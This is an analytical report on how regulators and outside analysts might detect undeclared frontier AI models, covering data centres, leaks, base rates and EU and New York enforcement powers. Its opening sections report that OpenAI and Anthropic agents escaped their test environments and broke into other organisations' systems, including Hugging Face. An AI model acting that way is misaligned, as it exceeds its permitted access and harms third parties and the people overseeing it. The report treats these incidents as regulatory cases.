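### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when both companies disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's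 outlet had not verified the Euronews report.

Lawyers object that the Act's research exemption covers testing. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, telling reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase. But the official added that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the statement and predicts that this broad interpretation will lead to legal battles.

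The companies have a good point that, on a literal reading of the Act, an escape does not put a model on the market. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that breaks into somebody's servers has not been supplied to anyone.

The Commission's better argument may be that some of the models were already on sale. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing before a model reaches the market, and it is hard to see how it could protect tests of a released one. One of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. Both companies have also signed the code of practice, under which they should manage systemic risks along a model's "entire" lifecycle. But the code applies only to models the Act covers, so it doesn't settle whether the Act covers one that has never been released.

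In early December, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is a different accusation from failing to notify.

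So even if the Commission won completely, that might not help an outsider looking for undeclared models. If the Act applies only once a model escapes, it does not cover a model that stays contained, however large. If Pistillo is right, the company would have to notify the Commission as soon as it used such a model in the EU. Until a court or the Commission decides, an outsider who proved that a large internal-only model exists could not say whether its developer had broken EU law.

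### Work that the model has produced

Some of what a useful model produces leaves the company, so Kwon and Casper's claim that internal use sends no signals to the outside world is too strong.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such a proof could contain errors.

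Five points are needed to claim that a model is unregistered. The manuscripts establish the first two, that the model exists and who made it, because OpenAI disclosed both. They are also better evidence of the model's ability than an advertisement, because anyone with the right software can confirm a Lean proof without trusting OpenAI, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the text.

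The manuscripts don't establish the model's size, because they don't show how many attempts failed or how much compute the model used for each problem. A medium-sized model that tries a problem ten thousand times may beat a larger one that tries it once. The unreleased model could also be a further-trained version of a released one, in which case most of its training compute went into a model the authorities may already know about.

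OpenAI chose to attribute the work to a model. If it had published the papers gradually under its employees' names, outsiders would have seen a small group of mathematicians become implausibly productive, and could have explained this by new hires or heavy use of a public model. Similarly, a company that suddenly ships far more code may have a better internal model, more engineers or a subscription to another company's product.

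Companies also mention internal models in passing. OpenAI disclosed in the document accompanying GPT-4's release that it had kept the model in-house for six months. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a programming agent built on its Gemini models, had made the company's data centres and the training of Gemini more efficient. Such statements are reliable evidence that a model exists, since a company has little reason to invent one that it could be asked to show. They usually come too late to reveal a hidden model, but they indicate how long a company tends to keep its models in-house.

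### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An internal model can also leave traces on somebody else's computers. The dates of the Hugging Face case, as OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage give them, are:

- **11 to 13 July 2026:** agents attacked Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.
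- **31 July:** European Commission officials confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of their incidents before the public knew, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not tell which model was behind it. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue had at first assumed from the attack's sophistication that a leading AI laboratory was involved. He was right, but several companies fit that description. OpenAI identified the source from its own records.

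The public can take much longer to learn of an internal model. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by AI models at three organisations. The Anadolu Agency reported the next day that the break-ins dated back to April and that one of the models responsible was internal. The public therefore learned of that model from its developer, about three months after the break-ins began.

Outsiders are unlikely to find hidden models through their accidents, because an intrusion has to happen, the victim has to notice it, and the developer has to admit it. A criminal group using a well-known public model could leave very similar traces. The officials' remark on 31 July shows that the Commission can know about an event before any outsider does.

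### Leaks

A leaked file can provide a model's name and its developer's description of it, which an intrusion doesn't. Early coverage of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in March 2026 reportedly drew on files from inside the company. Mythos later became a public name, so in this case the leak pointed to a real model.

Leaks that prove correct are easier to remember than those that don't. A codename in an internal document may refer to a model that nobody finished. The internal name that revealed the model behind Cursor's Composer 2 was stronger evidence, because a working product was sending it.

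Rumours are even weaker evidence. The America First Policy Institute relies on "some reports" that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026. That is plausible, since Anthropic trains new models frequently, but the institute does not identify the reports. The reports also give no figure for training compute, so even an accurate rumour would not show whether the successor was a new model or the old one with more training.

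Leaks also depend on someone being careless or acting on conscience. A large company with thousands of employees, contractors and draft announcements has far more ways to leak a document than a secretive laboratory with a few dozen staff, but the laboratory is more likely to have a model nobody has heard of.

### Buildings, power and chips

A company can keep a model off the internet, but the computers that train it need buildings, electricity and cooling. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres with satellite images, permits and company statements. The images show the size of a building and often the cooling equipment outside it. Analysts can estimate from these how much power the computers inside can use, and compare the estimate with permits for turbines or back-up generators. Images and permits can both appear months before a site opens.

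In its ranking of September 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. A rough calculation turns that into training compute. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, achieves 30 per cent of that on average, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. These are assumptions about a typical chip, not measurements of the site. Then:

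946,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 676,000 chips

676,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second

At that rate the site would reach New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in less than six days and the European threshold in about 14 hours. Over a year it could train more than 60 models at New York's threshold, one model far above it, or none if the company used it only to answer customers' questions, and the building would look the same from above in each case.

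Under the same assumptions, to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 39,000 chips and 54 megawatts, under 6 per cent of Colossus 2. For 10^25 FLOP, it needs about 3,900 chips and 5.4 megawatts. A site that small doesn't appear in a ranking of the largest data centres, and the developer could rent the same capacity in a much larger one. Satellite images are therefore most useful for monitoring the few companies that already get the most attention.

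Another problem is that the company that owns a data centre may not be the one training the model. MiniMax, for example, rents its training clusters, so an observer would learn nothing about MiniMax from a photograph of its suppliers' data centres.

Chip purchases have the same weakness, since cloud companies buy chips in bulk and divide them among their customers. A direct purchase is more informative. If a company with no cloud business and few users buys 40,000 advanced chips, they are most likely for training. But the purchase shows only that the company could cross a threshold.

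Physical evidence is better for ruling out large training runs. A developer that demonstrably had access to only 1,000 such chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost eleven years to reach 10^26. But to rule out a run this way, an outsider would have to know about all of the developer's chips, including rented ones.

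## How often open signals would catch a hidden model

Rankings, token counts, papers, leaks and satellite images each expose some models and miss others. Anyone who expects them to expose an undeclared frontier model between them has to accept four premises:

1. A model that capable leaves public signals.
2. Somebody notices the signals and suspects a model behind them.
3. The signals point to the right developer.
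4. The signals show that training compute passed a legal threshold.

### Where the premises fail

A model that the public can use always leaves signals. The best argument that outsiders could detect a model kept inside a company is that developing it takes large physical infrastructure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as detectable because large-scale development needs big clusters and data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. But a company can secretly train a model in a publicly known data centre. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, analysts sketch three ways China might handle a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. In one, the model never leaves laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

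Whether anyone notices a hidden model depends on how much attention its developer gets, and most attention goes to famous laboratories. When Hunter Alpha appeared, people were waiting for DeepSeek's next model and assumed this was it. Few people watch for new models from insurance companies, so if an insurer trained one above the European threshold and sold it as a claims assistant, thousands of customers could use it every day without asking how large it was.

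A product's brand usually identifies the developer, although Cursor's Composer 2 had a second company behind it. Outsiders have been fairly good at identifying who made codenamed models. Before the developer came forward, the leading theory was right for gpt2-chatbot, Quasar Alpha and Ox Alpha, and wrong for Hunter Alpha. Three out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent, and these cases drew unusual publicity. Evidence about internal-only models tends to start with a named company, so the uncertainty is usually about whether that company has a finished model rather than who the developer is.

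Whether a model crossed the compute threshold is the hardest thing to establish for all four kinds of undeclared model. Without published figures, an outsider's highest estimate of training compute can be 65 times the lowest, as it was for the hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, and the threshold will often fall within that range.

The table gives a verdict for each kind. "Found" means that an outsider could correctly name the model and the company to a regulator within a year, without the developer's help.

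| Kind | Premise most likely to fail | Chance of being found | Chance of also showing that it crossed a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model without notification | The threshold | Nearly certain | Perhaps one in five, and much higher if the developer publishes its training figures |
| Anonymous model | The threshold, then the developer | About two in three | Perhaps one in ten |
| Internal-only model | The existence of signals | Perhaps one in five at a closely watched laboratory, and one in twenty elsewhere | Very small |
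| Model from a developer nobody is watching | Noticing | Perhaps one in ten | Very small |

These chances are judgements, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The figure for anonymous models is slightly below the past rate of three in four because famous cases are probably easier to catch. The one in five for internal models is based mainly on leaks, since most other traces of such models came from their developers. Xiaomi is the closest thing to an example of an overlooked developer, and few people connected it with Hunter Alpha until it claimed the model.

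### Why most flags would be false

A regulator who receives a tip wants to know how likely it is that the accused company has a hidden model, which the table does not show. This probability depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common hidden models are among all the developers examined.

In an invented example, two of 200 developers hide a model. A signal, such as a sudden stop in publishing, flags half of the developers that hide a model and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. A second, independent signal is equally accurate.

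| | Developers hiding a model | Other developers | Share of these that hide a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Those with one signal | 1 | 9.9 | 9% |
| Those with both signals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

With one signal, about ten of every eleven accusations would be false. The signal wrongly flags only one honest developer in 20, but honest developers far outnumber those hiding a model.

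Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that a developer picked at random hides a model are 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. The signal is ten times as common among developers that hide a model as among those that don't (50 per cent against 5 per cent), so it raises the odds to 10 to 99. A second independent and equally strong signal would raise them to 100 to 99, and a third to 1,000 to 99, a probability of 91 per cent.

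Requiring two signals makes a lead more certain but finds only a quarter of the hidden models, and requiring three finds an eighth. An investigator who instead followed up every developer showing at least one of the two signals would find three quarters of the hidden models, but only 7 per cent of the leads would be correct.

Few public signals are as good as the one in the example. Even the CAPTA method, which needs access to the model, mistook known models for new ones about 5 per cent of the time. A habit of secrecy that multiplies the odds by 1.5 would raise the probability from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

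Nobody knows the base rate either. If 20 of the 200 developers were hiding a model, a flag from a single signal would be right 53 per cent of the time. There may also be few candidates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected only ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, few enough for an analyst to study each developer closely instead of relying on a crude flag. But that count leaves out unannounced models, and the lower European threshold covers more developers.

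### Signals that share a cause

The increase from 9 to 50 per cent requires the two signals to be independent, both among honest developers and among those hiding a model. Within each group, developers with the first signal must be no more likely than the rest to have the second. Real signals seldom meet this condition.

An honest, well-funded start-up that does basic research might hire people with experience of large training runs, rent a lot of computing capacity and publish nothing. All three signals would follow from its business plan, so an analyst who counted them separately would be counting one fact three times. Safe Superintelligence shows most of this pattern whether or not it has a finished model.

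In the invented example, suppose that half of the 9.9 honest developers with the first signal also have the second, instead of 5 per cent of them. The second signal still picks out half of the developers hiding a model. That leaves 0.5 correct accusations and about 5 false ones, so an accusation is right only 9 per cent of the time, the same as with the first signal alone.

Shared causes also make signals miss the same models. If three independent signals each caught half of all hidden models, together they would catch 87.5 per cent. But a careful developer can recruit privately, rent its chips and keep its staff quiet at the same time. If half of the developers leave no trace and the other half leave every trace, the three signals together still catch only half of the models, and adding more signals would not raise that share.

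Signals can also depend on each other because they share a source. Hunter Alpha's parameter count and context window both came from one profile page, and both seemed significant because of the same rumours about DeepSeek V4. Press reports that repeat one anonymous source aren't independent either.

Researchers who design inspections for AI treaties try to avoid this problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, with methods that include inspections, documents from data centre suppliers and cameras in data centres. The scheme also uses social media posts and news reports, but mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites, which outsiders have no right to carry out.

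### Models that reveal themselves

The known cases can't supply a detection rate, because in nearly all of them the public learned the answer from the developer. Xiaomi, Alibaba and Zhipu claimed their own codenamed models, and OpenAI announced the unreleased model behind its mathematics manuscripts. Composer 2 is an exception, but only because Cursor's software exposed the name of the model it was built on.

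Suppose ten companies have each admitted to a model they once kept hidden. The public record would be the same whether those were the only ones or another 90 companies had kept theirs hidden, in which case a tenth of the cases would have come to light.

People who look for spies have the same difficulty. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, points out that the most capable insiders may never be found, so organisations tend to underestimate how many they have.

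Codenamed models are a biased sample as well, since their developers chose to put them on public platforms.

### Counting what two lists miss

If two people search separately, you can estimate how many cases both missed from the overlap between their findings. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

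For hidden models, the two catches would be two lists. One could come from people who watch leaderboards and API platforms, and the other from people who follow hiring, filings and data centres. Let n1 and n2 be the lengths of the lists, m the number of models on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the first list should contain the same share of the second list as it does of all models:

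m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

If one list names 20 models, another names 15, and 12 appear on both, the estimated total N is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The two lists together name 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 models, so they have probably missed two. The estimated detection rate is 80 per cent for the first list and 60 per cent for the second.

With numbers this small, the standard error is about two models, so the lists may have missed none or as many as five. Errors in matching the lists matter as much, because one list may have a model under its codename and the other under its official name. If the analysts overlook three of the 12 matches for that reason, the estimated total rises to 33 models, with seven apparently missing from both lists.

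Dependence between the lists is a more serious problem. If both groups of searchers follow the same few famous companies, their lists will overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low. If one group reads only English and the other only Chinese, the lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

Some models can't appear on either list. If there are 25 models that these searchers could find and another 25 that run only inside secretive companies, the formula still gives 25, because it estimates only the number of models that could be found. The models that a regulator would worry about most are likely to be left out of that estimate.

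### What verification researchers estimate

The closest published estimates come from research on international agreements to limit AI, which would need a way to catch countries that cheat. This research is mostly about finding hidden chips or data centres rather than hidden models.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the chance of detection falls as a data centre gets smaller. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The times in the table assume 10^15 operations per second for each chip and 30 per cent utilisation, as the training times for Colossus 2 did, and do not come from the paper.

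| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 39 days | 386 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10.6 years | 106 years |

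They conclude that observers could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, if nobody tried to hide them. Smaller facilities would be much harder to detect. They think that if owners tried to hide their facilities, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The 10-megawatt boundary relies on one open analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer's classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four data centres are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

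A classifier that finds every large data centre can still produce too many false alarms to be useful. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Electricity records can also produce false alarms, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners draw a lot of power day and night too. The study cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, nearly all of which presumably have nothing to do with undeclared models.

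Reaching New York's legal threshold within 100 days would take about 39,000 chips, which would be visible if they stood in one purpose-built site. The European threshold needs only a tenth as many, too few for satellites to find reliably. A developer could also split a larger run among several small sites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes such decentralised training as a growing problem for inspectors.

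A government could make a large cluster harder to detect by powering it without the public grid, which few companies could do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

Another approach is to count the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. Its catalogue of large data centres, compiled from open sources, covers sites holding only 15 per cent of the stock. Epoch wasn't trying to find every site, so the 15 per cent doesn't measure how many chips a full search could locate. Still, it is much easier to learn who bought a chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about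 a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work.

*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres. Its supplement on covert projects, as quoted by one commenter, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence". The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and diverts the compute competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

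Other accounts of the plan give similar numbers. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips using customer records from companies such as Nvidia. The blog's author wrote some of the plan's text. Rodriguez and Cox write in a summary that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. All three figures come from the same project, so their agreement is not extra evidence. The AI Futures Project itself admits "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says its team members had different intuitions.

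Even a small undetected share of chips would be enough to break the laws discussed here. Losing track of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would mean about 20,000 to 283,000 missing chips. If each counts as one H100, the smaller number could reach New York's threshold in a little over six months and the larger in two weeks. Treaty researchers can accept such a loss because they mainly want to stop a secret project from overtaking everybody else, but a law that requires notification at 10^25 FLOP covers much smaller projects.

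These figures can't be used as an outsider's detection rate because they assume governments with inspectors, customs records and spies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, gives a fairly optimistic assessment of whether countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, but one scheme it describes would put special hardware in the data centres. An outsider has none of these resources. But a company that neglects to file a form is usually not running a covert operation, so it is easier to find than the cheating state in these studies.

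*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that open-source monitoring might be effective against rule-breakers who make no effort to hide. Its suggestions for finding covert projects include secure channels for whistleblowers, intercepted communications, financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, and sting operations. For unregistered models, this suggests that public signals would mostly catch careless or mistaken developers and companies that think the law doesn't apply to them.

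### A test with sealed answers

The way to replace these judgements with a measured detection rate is to run a test in which somebody knows the right answers. Parikh did this on a small scale when he identified ten models under random codenames, but all ten were already in his collection. A fuller test could work as follows:

1. Developers give a coordinator a sealed record for each model, with the developer's name, the training compute and the date when training finished. The coordinator publishes a cryptographic hash of each record, so that nobody can change it later.
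2. The coordinator adds cases where there is nothing to find, such as old models under new codenames, small models, and companies that have no unreleased model. The analysts don't learn how many of these there are.
3. Some developers agree to hide their models as well as they can, for example by reporting false token counts or keeping job advertisements offline.
4. At least two teams of analysts work separately, using only public information. For each case they give the probability that a model above the threshold exists, a ranked list of possible developers and a range for the training compute. They may also answer that they cannot tell.
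5. The coordinator opens the records and publishes the results for each of the four kinds separately.

The coordinator should report results for anonymous and internal models separately, because a good score on anonymous models would otherwise hide a poor one on internal models. The coordinator should also record how long each detection took. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for warnings that are early as well as reliable, and a regulator has little time to act if an analyst identifies a model only a week before its release.

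The test would have to be fairly large. If analysts found 15 of 30 hidden models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 31 to 69 per cent. They would have to clear 59 honest cases without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that they falsely accuse fewer than 5 per cent of honest developers. They would have to clear 299, also without a mistake, to show a rate below 1 per cent, which the example of 200 developers suggests they would need.

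Using two teams would also show how correlated their errors are. If each team misses 40 per cent of the models and the errors are independent, both should miss the same 16 per cent. If both miss the same 35 per cent, they are relying on nearly the same evidence. The coordinator could then apply the two-list formula to their findings and compare the estimate with the true number of models.

A cheaper version could start now with codenamed models on public platforms. Analysts would publish a hash of their prediction of who developed each new model, as Xi recommends, and reveal the prediction once the developer identified itself. Xi counted 20 anonymous releases in 2025 and 2026, so collecting 30 cases would take about three years. The platforms would have to agree, because OpenRouter's terms forbid reverse engineering. This version would measure only how well analysts identify developers, since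 everybody already knows the models exist.

Even the full test would probably overstate how often analysts would catch a hidden model. They would know there was something to find and would look harder than anyone does on an ordinary day. Companies with the most sensitive internal models would be the least likely to take part. Including an overlooked developer on a list of cases would also draw the analysts' attention to it, so to test whether they could find such developers, the coordinator would have to give them a deadline but no list.

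## What a regulator can do with a public lead

A lead that proves nothing by itself can still be useful to an authority, which can ask the company for information. An outsider has to infer training compute from a model's apparent size, and the highest plausible estimate may be 65 times the lowest. The developer has the real figure in its records. In the EU, the developer must provide that figure if the European Commission asks, and the Commission can fine it for refusing or giving a false one.

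The table shows what the Commission can add on each of the five points needed to show that a model is unregistered.

| What has to be true | What an outsider usually has | What the Commission can add |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | A product, or traces of an internal model | The company's answer |
| A particular company made it | A brand, or an inference from technical clues | That company's confirmation or denial |
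| Training compute exceeds the threshold | A wide estimate | The developer's own records |
| The law reaches the model | Public release dates and places | Exact dates, and details of any other model it was built on |
| The company did not declare it | Nothing | A search of the Commission's own files |

### From a suspicion to a question

The AI Office needs no special reason to look at public evidence. Under Article 89, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, it may take "the necessary actions to monitor" whether providers of general-purpose models comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official said the Office would follow market developments and concerns raised by national regulators and citizens. It could therefore examine a preprint about an anonymous model's token counts without anyone filing a complaint.

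The scientific panel offers a more formal route. Its 60 independent experts had held their first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times. Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Act sets no minimum probability for that suspicion. A size estimate whose range includes the threshold might be enough, especially if the developer has published nothing to contradict it.

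The alert must also explain its reasons and give a point of contact for the model's provider, so the panel can't send one about a codenamed model until somebody has a good idea of who made it. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. Before it uses its powers in response, it must inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

The information request is the most important power when a notification is missing. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documents it has to keep, or for any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance "with this Regulation". Because that wording covers the whole Act, the Commission can ask whether a provider should have notified it under Article 52. Mondaq describes the power more narrowly, as covering the articles on documentation and systemic risk (53 and 55).

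The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

The Commission can request information from the provider of any general-purpose model, including one far below 10^25 FLOP, so it can ask how much compute a model took without first showing that the answer is above the threshold. This partly avoids the circular problem that Kwon and Casper found in American proposals, where a regulator can demand facts only from companies it already knows the law covers. The problem returns if a company denies that its model is general-purpose, or keeps the model in-house, where the Act's reach is disputed.

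If a company answers such a question truthfully, the Commission learns whether the company owed a notification. If the company lies or does not reply, the Commission can fine it for that alone, even if the model turns out to be small.

### From an answer to a decision

If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, it may demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Independent experts can carry out the evaluation, and the provider can object to an expert who isn't independent. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission*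 (2026).

Full access to a model would not settle whether it crossed the compute threshold. Suppose the weights show that an anonymous model has one trillion parameters and uses 10 per cent of them for each token. If it processed between 15 and 36 trillion tokens in pre-training, the token formula gives 9 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Access narrows the range from 65-fold to 2.4-fold, but the range still includes the threshold. The developer's records contain the number of training tokens, so a document stating that number would be more useful for this question than access to the model.

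The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. This power is meant for models that the Commission did not know about or whose provider failed to notify it, according to the part of the Act reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Designation brings the model under the stricter duties and doesn't require showing that the provider was at fault.

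According to the European Commission's text of Article 52, once the Commission has designated a model in this second way, the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with "objective, detailed and new reasons". A company that thinks the decision was wrong from the start would therefore need a new argument.

The European Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the 15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below 500 million euros. A company with two billion euros in turnover could pay up to 60 million. A start-up with no sales could pay up to 15 million, which is roughly the lowest estimate of the cost of chip time for a 10^25 FLOP training run. When setting a fine, the Commission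 has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then see the evidence against it, with some limits to protect other companies' secrets. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Under the regulation of July 2026, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for its proceedings agrees that it may grant access to them. A researcher who sends the AI Office a dossier about a company should therefore expect that company's lawyers to read it if the case reaches the stage where the company gets access to the file.

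The Commission can use all its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market in the meantime if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. A late notification would be unlikely to meet that test.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests three weeks after these powers took effect. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said they had gone to more than 30 companies and covered two areas. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* lists the areas as model safety and security, and copyright.

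Accounts differ on what the number counts. Regnier's figure seems to include all the recipients. Mondaq applies it only to the copyright requests, which went to companies that had published no detailed summary of their training content and had not joined informal compliance talks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) also treats the copyright requests as a separate set of more than 30. It relays a Euractiv interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who said the security requests had left out some providers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

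Sources also disagree about when the Commission sent its first requests for information. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a spokesman said they had already gone out. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, which fits Borak's report. He is well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The later date may come from a message that Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn that weekend, though this is a guess. The Commission doesn't seem to have published the sending date.

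Mätzler adds that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". This raises the legal question of whether recipients must answer, because the Act lets recipients ignore one kind of simple request, as Mondaq explains. That kind belongs to the rules for AI systems. The Commission's text of Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction. It provides that the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Virkkunen had also said before August that answering would become mandatory, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

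The letters are not public, so their legal basis is an inference. If they relied on Article 91, as requests to model providers should, they were binding whatever their title. Regnier also used the word "simple", but to explain why the Commission was not naming the recipients. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes him as adding that the dialogue with all the companies was continuing. He probably meant that nobody was being accused of anything.

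### How the AI Office found the companies

The Commission has not explained how it chose the recipients, but it could have used a simple method for the copyright requests. The AI Office can check which providers have published a training summary, and it knows which have been talking to it. Removing both groups from a list of known providers would leave the group that Mondaq describes.

Outsiders had already looked for published training data summaries. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported finding none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. It assessed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and judged four adequate. The same month, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including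 the summary, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Outsiders can't use the same method to find a missing notification, because notifications aren't public. The method also starts from a list of known providers, so it would have missed a company not known as an AI developer, such as an insurer.

### Whether anyone has been pursued for not notifying

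As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a regulator designating an undeclared model or bringing a case against a provider for failing to notify. The reported security questions were about protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring models after release. No published account mentions a question about training compute or notification. The proceedings the Commission was planning against OpenAI and Anthropic concern break-ins by their agents.

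This doesn't show that every provider has complied, because the powers were only four months old. The European Commission's approach also makes a public case unlikely. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal dialogue as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient. A company that had overlooked the form would probably hear from the AI Office, send a notification late and agree to improve its procedures. Outsiders would see none of this, and the person who supplied the lead might never learn whether it was right, which makes it even harder to measure how reliable such leads are.

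The AI Office also has few people for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. A Pour Demain report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

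Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited resources on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible if the aim is to reduce the largest known risks, but a developer the Office has overlooked is likely to stay overlooked unless somebody reports it.

### New York

New York will have a list of registered companies to check against, but little is public about how it will find companies that haven't registered. When the filing portal opened, Infobae reported that the state can act against those companies, but a spokeswoman gave no details of how. On 17 November, the state's Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law. Registration isn't due yet, so no company has broken the duty to register.

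The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to the National Law Review, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover violations such as not publishing required documents, making misleading statements or not reporting an incident. A separate provision sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for certain filing failures and false information. The daily penalty probably applies to a company that doesn't register, since registering means filing a disclosure statement.

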